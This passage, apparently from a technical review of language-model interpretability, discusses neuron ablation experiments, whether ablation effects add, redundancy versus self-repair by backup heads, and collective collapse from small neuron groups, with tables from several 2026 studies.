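Suppose the log-odds of a vowel-initial word (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other words) are 9 when all six neurons are on. This is a probability of 99.99%. Each ablated neuron then subtracts a fixed vote: 4.6 for layer 14, 4.2 for layer 5, 2.2 for layer 12 and 2.5 for the other three together. If the ablation changes only the balance between the two kinds of word, the divergence is close to

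0.06 + ln(1 + e^(−log-odds))

where 0.06 is the divergence with all six neurons on. These are the values in the last column of the table.

Ablating only the layer-14 neuron lowers the log-odds of a vowel-initial word from 9 to 4.4, which still leaves its probability at 98.8%. When the rest of the group is already ablated, the log-odds are 0.1, or about 52%, and ablating this neuron too lowers the probability to 1%. The neuron adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases, but ablating it changes the prediction only when the log-odds are near zero.

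This calculation uses six fitted numbers to match eight averages, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the votes add. It does show that the averages can be explained without the neurons responding to each other's absence. If the votes do add, the group resembles the weighted toy system. An easy test would be to measure the log-odds for all 64 subsets and check whether each neuron subtracts the same amount regardless of which others are on.

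### Groups that depend on one member

A group can depend on a single neuron. In the group that copies names from earlier text, ablating one layer-23 neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is necessary, at least when the other feed-forward neurons in the group's layers are off.

Shilov and colleagues also ablated every subset of neurons in each of two nine-neuron communities. For the "is" or "are" community, they highlight the ablations that leave one layer-19 neuron intact, and for the plural -s community, those that leave two neurons in layers 0 and 1 intact. This suggests that these groups, too, rely mainly on one or two neurons.

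How the neurons in a community work together may explain the difference. Shilov and colleagues suggest that in some groups the neurons carry out successive steps, while in others they repeatedly add the same one or two directions to the residual stream. The first kind of group would fail if any step were missing, whereas the second could lose a neuron and still add most of the signal. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found something like the second arrangement in a purpose-built model with 125 million parameters, which used the features that its readable units track even though the units were individually redundant.

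### Changing an answer with 12 neurons

If a community passes, ablating it is enough to change a prediction, but ablating a smaller part of it might work just as well. In a well-known example from a Goodfire essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" when 18 neurons are removed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires. The 32-billion-parameter model did not fit in the available memory, so Yavuz used three smaller models and selected new neurons in each.

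The experiment uses two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model must first identify Simba as the main character. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that each model could answer.

For each question, Yavuz chose 12 hidden neurons and patched them, replacing their activations at the last token with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons and measured the margin, here the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba". The answer flips when the margin falls below zero.

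| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer flips with all 12 neurons patched | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answer flips with 12 random neurons patched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions where one neuron is enough | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |
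| Variation in subset effects that an additive model explains (R²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

In the 28 cases where the answer flipped, patching all 12 neurons was never necessary, and in 8 of them patching a single neuron was enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

The margin shrank smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons. Only 22 of the 2,112 neuron pairs had a joint effect that clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects. Larger subsets were mildly subadditive, with joint effects averaging about 20% less than the sum. Recording only the model's answer would still show a sudden switch from "Scar" to "Simba", because the top answer changes at a single point even when the margin changes steadily.

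### What separate groups mean

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. If disturbing either subset is enough to lose "Scar", the original answer depended on both, and neither could make up for the other, so the subsets are not redundant. This cannot happen in an OR system, because the only minimal set is the whole group.

Patching complicates this reading because it adds a signal as well as removing one. Across all three models, it lowered the logit of the correct answer by a median of 3.7 and raised that of the intermediate answer ("Simba") by 4.1. Some subsets may therefore flip the answer mainly by promoting "Simba". But patching in values from a completely different two-step question also lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect is probably plain disruption.

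Separate flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and treats the pattern as exploratory, but there is a simple arithmetic reason to expect it. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. With a margin of 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so two separate groups are easy to find. With a margin of 6.5, seven neurons are needed, and any two groups of seven must share at least two. The number of separate groups therefore depends on how close the model was to changing its answer, as well as on how the neurons work together.

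The groups were specific to their questions. When Yavuz rephrased a question, the subsets kept almost the same order of effectiveness. Applying the corresponding patch to the same neurons on a different question had a median effect of between 9% and 18% of the margin, compared with 150% to 190% on their own question.

The study tested small models on few questions, and Yavuz drew only one random control group per question. The selection also favours neurons with individual effects. Six of the 12 had the largest measured effects alone, and the other six ranked next in a gradient estimate, so the method could easily have missed a group whose members matter only together.

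### A group with no information about the question

In another experiment, Yavuz shows that an additive, reliable effect can still be misleading. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The 12 neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, with an R² of 0.99 and no interacting pairs. They also carried over to ten new questions.

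But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin didn't change. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically differing from their average by only 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing removed a constant that the model relies on, and there was no sign that it removed information about Paris or Stockholm.

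Resampling would probably leave the "an" group's effect intact too, if the values came from other prompts ending in "an". In this case, however, the part of the values that stays constant across these prompts is the relevant information, since the neurons only need to signal that the last word was "an". A useful control must therefore vary whatever the behaviour depends on, which for the "an" group would mean taking values from prompts that end in "a".

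### Subject–verb agreement

Other behaviours involve larger groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between verb forms, such as "is" and "are", after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by a gradient-based score and used mean ablation to test groups of different sizes.

They report two measures, both based on the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. Faithfulness is the share of this difference that remains when they ablate everything outside the group, and completeness is the share that remains when they ablate the group itself. A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. About 100 of the model's around 459,000 feed-forward neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form, and about 200 came close to perfect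 on both measures.

These figures are for hidden units. When Arora and colleagues used the output coordinates of the feed-forward blocks instead, they needed groups about 100 times as large. Every hidden unit in a layer can add to each output coordinate, so it is hard to isolate one behaviour by ablating a few coordinates. This may be one reason ablating the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found damages everything at once.

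A completeness near zero means that the 200 neurons are jointly necessary for agreement. Arora and colleagues did not test different subsets of the group, so the result does not show whether agreement declines gradually or suddenly as more of them are ablated.

In the same paper, a model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as Dallas. Rescaling a single layer-23 neuron to somewhere between zero and twice its normal activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

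### Where additivity nearly holds

*Perturbation Probing* tested additivity directly. Liu, Li and Wu measured F, the gap between the average logits of two sets of possible first words in a reply. They ablated neurons singly and in pairs, and calculated

ε(i, j) = |ΔF(ij) − ΔF(i) − ΔF(j)| / |ΔF(ij)|

where ΔF is the change in the gap. If the two effects add exactly, ε is 0. If the neurons are perfect copies, so that ablating either one alone does nothing, ε is 1. It is also 1 if two neurons work strictly in series and ablating either one does all the damage. In each of four models, they tested all 105 pairs of the 15 highest-ranked neurons:

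| Model | Mean ε, same layer | Mean ε, different layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The results for the last two models are only noise, because their neurons had effects too small to measure reliably. In Qwen3-4B, the pairs departed from additivity by 2% to 3%. By comparison, pairs among the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an ε of about 0.4 in excess loss.

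Neurons in the same layer should interact less than neurons in different layers. They all receive the same input, so ablating one does not change the activations of the others, and the block adds up the remaining outputs. Ablating a neuron in an earlier layer alters the input to a neuron in a later layer and can change its activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, ε was about four times as high for pairs in different layers as for pairs in the same layer.

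Liu, Li and Wu overstate slightly when they call additivity within a layer exact, because later layers may not respond in proportion to the combined change. The claim is closest to true in the last layer, which contained seven of the 15 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

The values for Qwen3-4B are also low partly because Liu, Li and Wu counted only pairs in which at least one neuron changed F by more than 0.5. If one neuron changes F by 1, the other by 0.02, and the two together by 1.04, the weaker neuron's contribution has doubled, but ε is only 0.02. The test therefore shows that an additive ranking works well for neurons with strong individual effects, but it provides little evidence about neurons that matter only when others are off.

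### How often a behaviour disappears all at once

For single behaviours, graded loss appears to be more common than collective collapse. The "an" community comes closest to collective collapse, but in some orders of ablation the damage builds up over several steps. Only the degenerate knowledge neurons might match the pattern of the four Llama neurons, where any one remaining neuron is enough to prevent collapse. However, the test for degenerate knowledge neurons is a significant drop in one fact's probability, which is a much weaker requirement than collapse.

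Abrupt cases may be more common than they appear because of how researchers choose neurons. All three of the 2026 studies that chose groups for a particular prediction relied on gradients, and in a pure OR system the gradient of every member is close to zero. Shilov and colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping five neurons in each layer however low their scores are, so weakly scoring neurons like those in the "an" group can still be selected. Their method could still miss a group of perfect copies if other neurons have small but detectable effects of their own.

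Ablating random halves of a few hundred candidate neurons would give a fairer estimate, because it does not depend on gradients. If the behaviour usually survived but sometimes disappeared completely, while predictions on unrelated text stayed the same, the likely cause would be a small critical group of neurons.

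## Compensation by other components after damage

When ablating a neuron barely affects a model, the cause may be redundancy or compensation. With redundancy, the rest of the network was already doing enough without the neuron, as in the OR system, where every copy is active from the start. With compensation, also known as self-repair, the rest of the network changes in response to the loss. Either can make the damage from ablating neurons together exceed the sum of the separate effects.

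Ablation results alone cannot distinguish redundancy from compensation. Suppose a behaviour works whenever units A and B together supply at least 5. In a redundant pair, each unit always supplies 5. In a compensating pair, A supplies 5 and B supplies nothing, but B's output rises to 5 when A is off. In both cases, the behaviour survives the loss of either unit and fails when both are off.

| | Redundant pair | Compensating pair |
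|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | works | works |
| Ablate B | works | works |
| Ablate both | fails | fails |
| B's output with A on | 5 | 0 |
| B's output with A off | 5 | 5 |
| Ablate A and hold B at its usual output | works | fails |

Freezing, the test in the last row, distinguishes the two. The experimenter records B's output in the intact model, ablates A, and runs the same text again with B held at the recorded value. If freezing B makes the damage worse, B was compensating. A change in B's output after A is ablated is weaker evidence, because the change may not affect the behaviour.

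Some claims of compensation rest on ablations alone. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and ablates heads that favour the answer expected from prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when all 21 heads were ablated together did not change when any one of them was ablated alone. The figure was 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B. The paper describes this as the share of examples that are fully compensated. But ablating a single head still lowered the expected answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Each head could be adding a fixed share to a total, like the units of the weighted toy system, without responding to the loss of another.

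### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known case of compensation comes from Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads supplied part of the missing signal. Eight of these are known as backup name movers.

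Backup heads explain only part of the compensation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later head contributed to the difference between the right name's logit and the other name's, before and after the name movers were turned off. Two heads that normally reduce this difference accounted for 39% of the total change. They suppress whatever name the model is about to predict, so they have less to suppress without the name movers.

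*The Hydra Effect* found similar behaviour in whole layers of a larger model answering factual questions. When one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. Late feed-forward blocks also normally lower the score of the most likely token, an opposing role like that of the two heads in GPT-2 small. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, so a network can develop it without having units randomly removed during training.

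### How much comes from normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct next token, leaving out anything that later components do with that output. They then defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

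If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Across a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation and doesn't require any other head or neuron to change. Ablating a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains. If the correct token has a logit of 15, scaling it up by 2% adds 0.3, which offsets more than half the loss of a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. They trace another part to small sets of feed-forward neurons that normally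 erase the output of earlier components and that differ from prompt to prompt.

The choice of replacement value affected the result. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time under resampling and every time under zero ablation.

Later estimates of normalisation's share of the compensation are lower, though they measure different things. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, held every normalisation divisor in GPT-2 small at its intact value. The backup heads' effects still grew when the name movers were switched off, by 81% as much as when the divisors were free to change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the share at no more than 4.5% for the neurons and other small units they checked in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

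### Ablating the backups too

Gong and colleagues re-examined the name movers and compared the effect of ablating each group with the sum of the effects of ablating its members individually. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group of heads alone appears to do little damage. Ablating both does nearly twice the damage predicted by adding their separate effects, while the effects of ablating random sets of eleven heads were about additive. The model is still far from collapse, since half the margin remains and it picks the right name about 71% of the time. For the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the joint effect was 126 times the sum of the individual effects.

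The heads' direct contributions to the margin show what changed:

| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Model's margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they are partly redundant copies. Their contribution rose by 1.11 after the ablation, which looks like compensation. The other heads' total contribution rose by 1.16, so the eight backups account for only about half of the increase.

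With the name movers ablated, freezing the eight backups at their intact outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response matters. This drop is smaller than the 1.11 they had gained, perhaps because other heads again compensated for part of the loss.

### The conditional score

A backup head is hard to find by ablating heads one at a time, because its effect in the intact model is small. Gong and colleagues therefore ask how much a head's effect grows once a chosen primary set, here the name movers, is gone. Their score takes three steps:

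1. Ablate the head in the intact model and record how every logit changes.
2. Ablate the primary set, then ablate the head as well, and record the further change in every logit.
3. Measure the size of both changes and subtract the first from the second.

The size of a change v is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities p:

size(v) = Σ p(token) × (v(token) − weighted mean of v)²

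Subtracting the mean removes any shift that all logits share, which softmax ignores. For small changes, the size of the remaining change is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the ablation causes. The difference between the two logit changes equals the sum of the interaction terms of every order between the head and members of the primary set. The score therefore reflects high-order interactions without measuring each one. Scoring 141 candidate heads takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus the intact run.

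Gong and colleagues evaluated the score by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 0.5. In the first version of the paper, single ablations scored 0.33 and the conditional score 0.91. In a revised version, which uses the full vocabulary at the answer position, the values are 0.60 and 0.94. Six of the eight backups were among the top 20 heads.

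The score depends on the choice of primary set. It fell to 0.43 when Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with random heads whose removal did about the same damage. In the first version of the paper, a gradient score calculated after ablating the name movers reached only 0.63, and Gong and colleagues concluded that gradients were the wrong kind of measure. The revised version weakens that conclusion, because subtracting the intact model's gradient score from the damaged model's gave up to 0.94. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing the two states, and gradients can find backups if researchers measure them in both.

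However, a high score does not prove compensation. In a proof, Gong and colleagues construct a backup whose activation is 1 with or without the primary set. Later computation uses the backup only when the primary signal is missing. The backup therefore gets a high score, but its output never changes, so it counts as redundancy under the freezing test. The four Llama neurons would also score highly, whether or not their activations change, because ablating any one of them does far more damage when the other three are off.

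The score also poorly predicts the results of freezing. Gong and colleagues froze heads one at a time in twelve tests, covering four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small. The rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried averaged only 0.12. The score is useful for finding candidates, but each still needs a freezing test.

Almost all of this evidence concerns attention heads, and only GPT-2 small's name-mover circuit has documented backups to check against. Gong and colleagues also applied the score to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in eight other models. In every model, ablating the ten heads selected with it, along with the main induction heads, did more damage than ablating random ones. For feed-forward neurons, they report only that the method runs on blocks of neurons in GPT-2 small.

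### Does ablation switch anything on?

Ahmad and colleagues provide evidence from individual neurons and dispute the usual view that a dormant backup becomes active after damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differ only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved these core neurons in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on its opposite, instead of simply ablating them.

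Later units responded in proportion. Within the range between the two natural values, a unit's contribution to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

The dose is +1 in the intact model, 0 when the core neurons carry no information about the answer, and −1 when they have the opposite statement's values. If the slope γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the core signal weakens. Of 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron went from lowering the margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 over the full set of doses, which extended beyond the natural range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation occurs when damage releases an opposition already present in the intact model.

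The backup heads in GPT-2 small also fit a gradual response. When Gong and colleagues turned down the name mover heads in four equal steps, the size of the backup heads' output rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%.

Joint damage can still be superadditive when one component compensates in proportion to the output another loses. Suppose component A outputs 4 and component B outputs 3 minus half of A's output, so B outputs 1 and the total is 5. Ablating A leaves 3, ablating B leaves 4, and ablating both leaves 0. The separate losses are 2 and 1, which sum to 3, but the joint loss is 5. If B always output 1, the separate losses would be 4 and 1, which sum to the joint loss of 5.

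Opposition of this kind seems common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The correction grew and shrank with the earlier layer's output, so weakening a layer also weakens the correction, which can look like repair. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

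Ahmad and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they offer one explanation for self-repair in general. They tested only one true-or-false task and the name-mover circuit, and they chose units whose weights favour or suppress readable words about truth. The linear rule also holds only within the natural range, and zero ablation can fall well outside it. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, a stronger "false" signal than the false statement produces. Zeroing a massive activation departs even further from normal values, so the linear rule may not apply to whole-model collapse.

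### Neuron sets that disable a whole model

The experiments on whole-model collapse do not show that other components compensate for ablated neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the perplexities measured after ablating subsets of the four critical neurons would be the same whether a surviving neuron's usual output is enough to prevent collapse or the neuron changes its output to make up for the ablated ones.

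The model's architecture rules out part of the second explanation. On a fixed text, ablating a neuron cannot change anything computed in earlier layers, so whichever of the four neurons the model computes first has the same output when the other three are ablated. Perplexity stays below 25 when only that neuron is left, so its usual output must be enough, given whatever later parts of the model do with it.

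Those later parts could still compensate, most obviously through normalisation. In the earlier example of four neurons that share one large coordinate, removing three of them barely lowers the coordinate's normalised value, because the divisor shrinks too. If the divisor stayed at its value from before the ablation, the normalised value would fall by three quarters.

One could settle this by ablating three of the four neurons and freezing the rest of the system piece by piece. Holding the fourth neuron at its intact activation would show whether its own response matters. Holding the normalisation divisors fixed would test the rescaling, and freezing small groups of later heads and neurons would test for other backups. If perplexity stayed near 23 in every case, the four neurons would be redundant copies. If it rose into the thousands when one part was frozen, that part would have been compensating.

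The groups of frozen components have to stay small because a later component's output before ablation already includes the effect of the ablated neurons. Freezing every downstream component at that output would restore the missing signal and hide the damage. Freezing random groups of the same size from the same layers would show how much harm freezing does by itself.

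## What collective collapse implies for explanations by single neurons

Researchers who explain a model neuron by neuron often ablate each neuron and infer its function from what goes wrong. Collective collapse seems to show that this is a mistake. The argument has four steps:

1. Ablating the whole group abolishes the behaviour.
2. Ablating any one member, with the rest intact, does not.
3. So no member is individually necessary.
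4. So the function belongs to the group and not to its members.

The subset ablations in the two small Llama models support steps 1 and 2, and step 3 follows by definition. Qin and colleagues come close to stating step 4 when they describe the critical neurons as "a collective computational unit rather than individual switches".

But step 4 does not follow without a further premise, that a component performs a function only if the function fails without it. This premise is false for any system with spare components. An aircraft that can fly on any one of its four engines stays in the air when it loses one, yet every engine produces thrust. Likewise, each unit in the OR system can perform the whole function alone.

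Step 4 can still be true of other systems. Suppose a network stores a number x as three numbers, r, x + r and x + 2r, where r is random. Any two of them are enough to calculate x, but one alone gives no information about it. The network can therefore lose any one of the three without losing x, but not all three, so steps 1 to 3 hold here too, and the information does belong to the group. Telling this system from an OR system requires testing what one member can do when the others are gone.

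### Reading the subset table in reverse

Ablating three of the four neurons leaves the model in the same state as ablating all four and then restoring one, so the subset table also shows the effect of restoring each neuron. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, restoring any one neuron reduces perplexity from 1.59 million to below 25. This removes 97% to 98% of the excess loss, compared with 92% to 99% in the 3B model.

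Each of the four neurons is therefore sufficient in context, because it supplies something that the rest of the model needs to produce language. The simplest explanation is that all four carry one quantity in parallel and that later layers need only a minimum amount of it.

The rescues are further evidence against the tightly coupled circuit that Qin and colleagues propose, in which each neuron depends critically on the others. In such a circuit, a single neuron left intact would lack the others it depends on, yet leaving any one of the four intact can rescue the model.

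Qin and colleagues add that the remaining neurons can partly compensate through shared pathways. This fits the table better, but it describes redundancy, which is hard to reconcile with critical dependence. The large four-way interaction is real, but it probably arises in later layers, which respond to the combined output of the four neurons, rather than from any exchange between them.

### Treating the group as the unit

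Even if each neuron alone can keep the model working, there are good reasons to describe the group as a whole. The rule "the model works as long as at least one of these four neurons is on" roughly predicts all 16 rows of the table, which no sum of four separate effects can do. Halpern's modified definition also counts the group as the cause and each neuron as only a part of it.

Groups of neurons can also have very clear functions. The community responsible for vowel-initial words after "an" passed Shilov and colleagues' necessity and sufficiency tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". Ablating its members one at a time would not have revealed any sign of this function.

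A group's boundary can be arbitrary. If training had produced a fifth copy of the same neuron, the minimal set would have had five members and the same function. Yavuz warns that minimal sets are minimal only relative to the candidates tested, and cites *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models. Shilov and colleagues note that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms, but their clustering assigns each neuron to only one group at each level of coarseness.

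Naming a group also doesn't show how much the group depends on each of its neurons. The community that copies names depends heavily on one neuron, while the Llama model still works without any one of its four neurons.

### Several neurons, one direction

A direction in the residual stream can be necessary even when no single neuron is. Suppose the four neurons all add to the same direction, and later layers need the total to exceed some level. Removing one neuron leaves the total above that level, but removing the direction takes away all four contributions. In this case, a single-feature explanation is wrong if the feature is a neuron but can still hold if it is a direction.

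This way of saving the account is attractive but can become trivial. For any OR system, one can define a variable that is 1 when at least one unit is on, and that variable is necessary by construction. A direction explains more than this only if the model uses it. If it does, deleting the direction from the stream after the last of the four neurons, with all four left on, should make the model collapse. Restoring only the direction with all four off, as in the proposed test of massive activations, should reverse the collapse.

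The four neurons might also all contribute to the vector's length rather than to a shared direction. On the normalisation account, they could write to separate coordinates and still substitute for one another, because any large coordinate keeps the divisor large. Deleting any one direction would then do little, and a method that looks only for directions would miss the common cause.

### General infrastructure

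Ablating the critical neurons removed every ability that Qin and colleagues tested in three large models, so the collapse gives no reason to connect the neurons with any one of those abilities. The neurons may be like a building's power supply. Cutting the power stops every lift but doesn't explain how a lift chooses its next floor.

Yavuz's experiment with capital cities shows that ablating a single neuron can have a clear effect even when the neuron doesn't appear to hold the information being tested. Ablating one layer-14 neuron in Qwen3-0.6B had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two answer options. It also had the largest effect on ten new questions. Yet this neuron was one of the 12 whose nearly constant output showed no sign of holding information about a particular capital.

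A full explanation of how the model predicts the next token still has to include infrastructure, meaning whatever keeps normalisation and attention within their usual range. The infrastructure interpretation also doesn't fit every group. Without its six "an" neurons, Llama-3.1-8B still predicts sensible words, but more of them begin with a consonant. Replacing the keystone neurons with constants did not restore the model, so removing a group can disable a whole model even if the group doesn't act as a simple constant.

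Partly suppressing the critical neurons would help to show whether they serve only as general infrastructure. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scaling them to half strength does little harm but scaling them to 0.3 is disastrous, so some strength in between should leave the model only partly broken. If grammar, arithmetic and factual recall all declined together at that strength, the neurons would look like infrastructure. If one ability failed well before the others, they would probably have a more specific role as well.

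### Additivity near the intact model

Nearly any smooth response looks like a straight line over a small enough range. Adding up each neuron's effect on the output, measured near the intact model, can therefore be accurate for small changes but badly wrong for deletion. Neurons such as those in Qwen3-4B, whose pairs depart from additivity by only 2% to 3%, directly support this defence of additive attribution.

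Further support comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state at one point as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features on each prompt and removed random subsets of them. They then fitted an additive model to the results and calculated

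residual = variance the additive model leaves unexplained / total variance across subsets

The residual is provably zero if the rest of the network is affine, meaning its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. The median residual was above zero in all 57 settings, but it was often small, such as about 2% for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B. Removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected of a local approximation.

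The test could have detected a group like the four Llama neurons. Each subset leaves out each feature with probability one half, so a particular group of four would be entirely absent from about 24 of the 384 subsets tried on each prompt. A group of eight would be absent from only one or two. But all 16 features come from one layer and one token, so the test could not have found a group that spans several layers.

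For the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the same calculation gives a residual of about 70%, so even the best additive fit to all 16 subsets explains only about 30% of the variance in excess loss. That fit uses data from the collapse. An analyst who adds up the effects of ablating each neuron alone in the intact model lacks that data and gets no warning of where the approximation fails.

Ma and colleagues also had difficulty predicting the effects of larger interventions. When they steered Llama-3.1 8B by adding combinations of 16 published feature directions, an additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained on a set of exam questions. Including interactions between every pair of directions reduced this to 39%. People who combine steering directions usually want a large change in behaviour, and effects measured separately are least reliable for predicting large changes.

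### What a null result licenses

If a researcher zeroes one neuron and the score does not change, this supports only the claim that zeroing the neuron has no measurable effect on that score, on those inputs, with every other component intact. The neuron may still contribute to the behavior being scored, and zeroing it may harm performance once another component has been removed.

Ablating a single neuron can give a very misleading picture of its role. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ablating neuron 3 alone slightly improves the model, which suggests that the neuron is useless or even harmful. But when the other three neurons are ablated, keeping neuron 3 active prevents about 97% of the damage caused by ablating all four.

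Null results for single neurons also don't show that those neurons can be safely removed together. Suppose an engineer shrinks the 1B model by deleting every neuron whose ablation on its own adds less than 0.05 to the excess loss. All four critical neurons meet this criterion, and deleting them together destroys the model. Testing the neurons in batches and retesting the whole model after each batch would catch the mistake.

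Ablating all the candidates and then restoring each one alone, much as denoising does, usefully complements single ablation. For n candidates this takes n + 1 runs. If ablating a neuron has no effect but restoring it rescues the behaviour, the neuron is part of a redundant system. A neuron may still contribute even if neither test shows an effect, as in the two-of-four system.

Rankings by single effects have the same problems. They place redundant components too low, and the order within a redundant group can be meaningless. In the 3B model, neuron 0 has the largest single effect of the four but rescues the model least. A ranking works best when effects are close to additive and the question is about small changes, or when a few components have strong effects of their own.

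A positive result for a group of neurons also needs careful interpretation. In Goodfire's *Lion King* example, removing 18 neurons lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. Yavuz thinks such a result proves that one sufficient intervention exists but does not describe the mechanism the model needs. He recommends also reporting a control that takes activations from other inputs, the sizes of the subsets that are enough to change the answer, and the model's original margin.

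### Whether sparse-autoencoder features escape the problem

SAE features could in principle solve the problem of redundant neurons. If several neurons write to one direction, an SAE trained on a later point in the network might represent that direction as a single feature. Ablating the feature would then remove all of their contributions to that direction.

Single features are often dispensable too. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features one at a time in an image classifier. None of these ablations changed the predicted class of any image, even the 50 that activated each feature most strongly.

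Joint ablation can have a much larger effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removed sets of features that seemed to support learning from examples in the prompt. Removing nine features lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The nine features are therefore jointly necessary for most of the accuracy, but this result does not show whether removing one of them would cause most of the drop or whether accuracy falls only once several are removed.

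The clearest sign of collective effects among SAE features comes from Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, massive activations cause between 70% and 99.9% of the variance to lie along one direction. Most of their SAEs built this direction from dozens of features, where an ideal SAE would use one. Each feature pointed partly along the direction and partly elsewhere, and the unwanted parts cancelled out.

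For Qwen-2.5-7B, they took the 50 features with the largest single effects and removed three things in turn: the part of each feature along the dominant direction, the part outside it, and the whole feature. The table gives the resulting increase in loss, on the same scale as excess loss:

| What they removed from the 50 features | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Part along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
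| Part outside it | 5.07 | 1.98 |
| Whole features | 5.50 | 5.65 |

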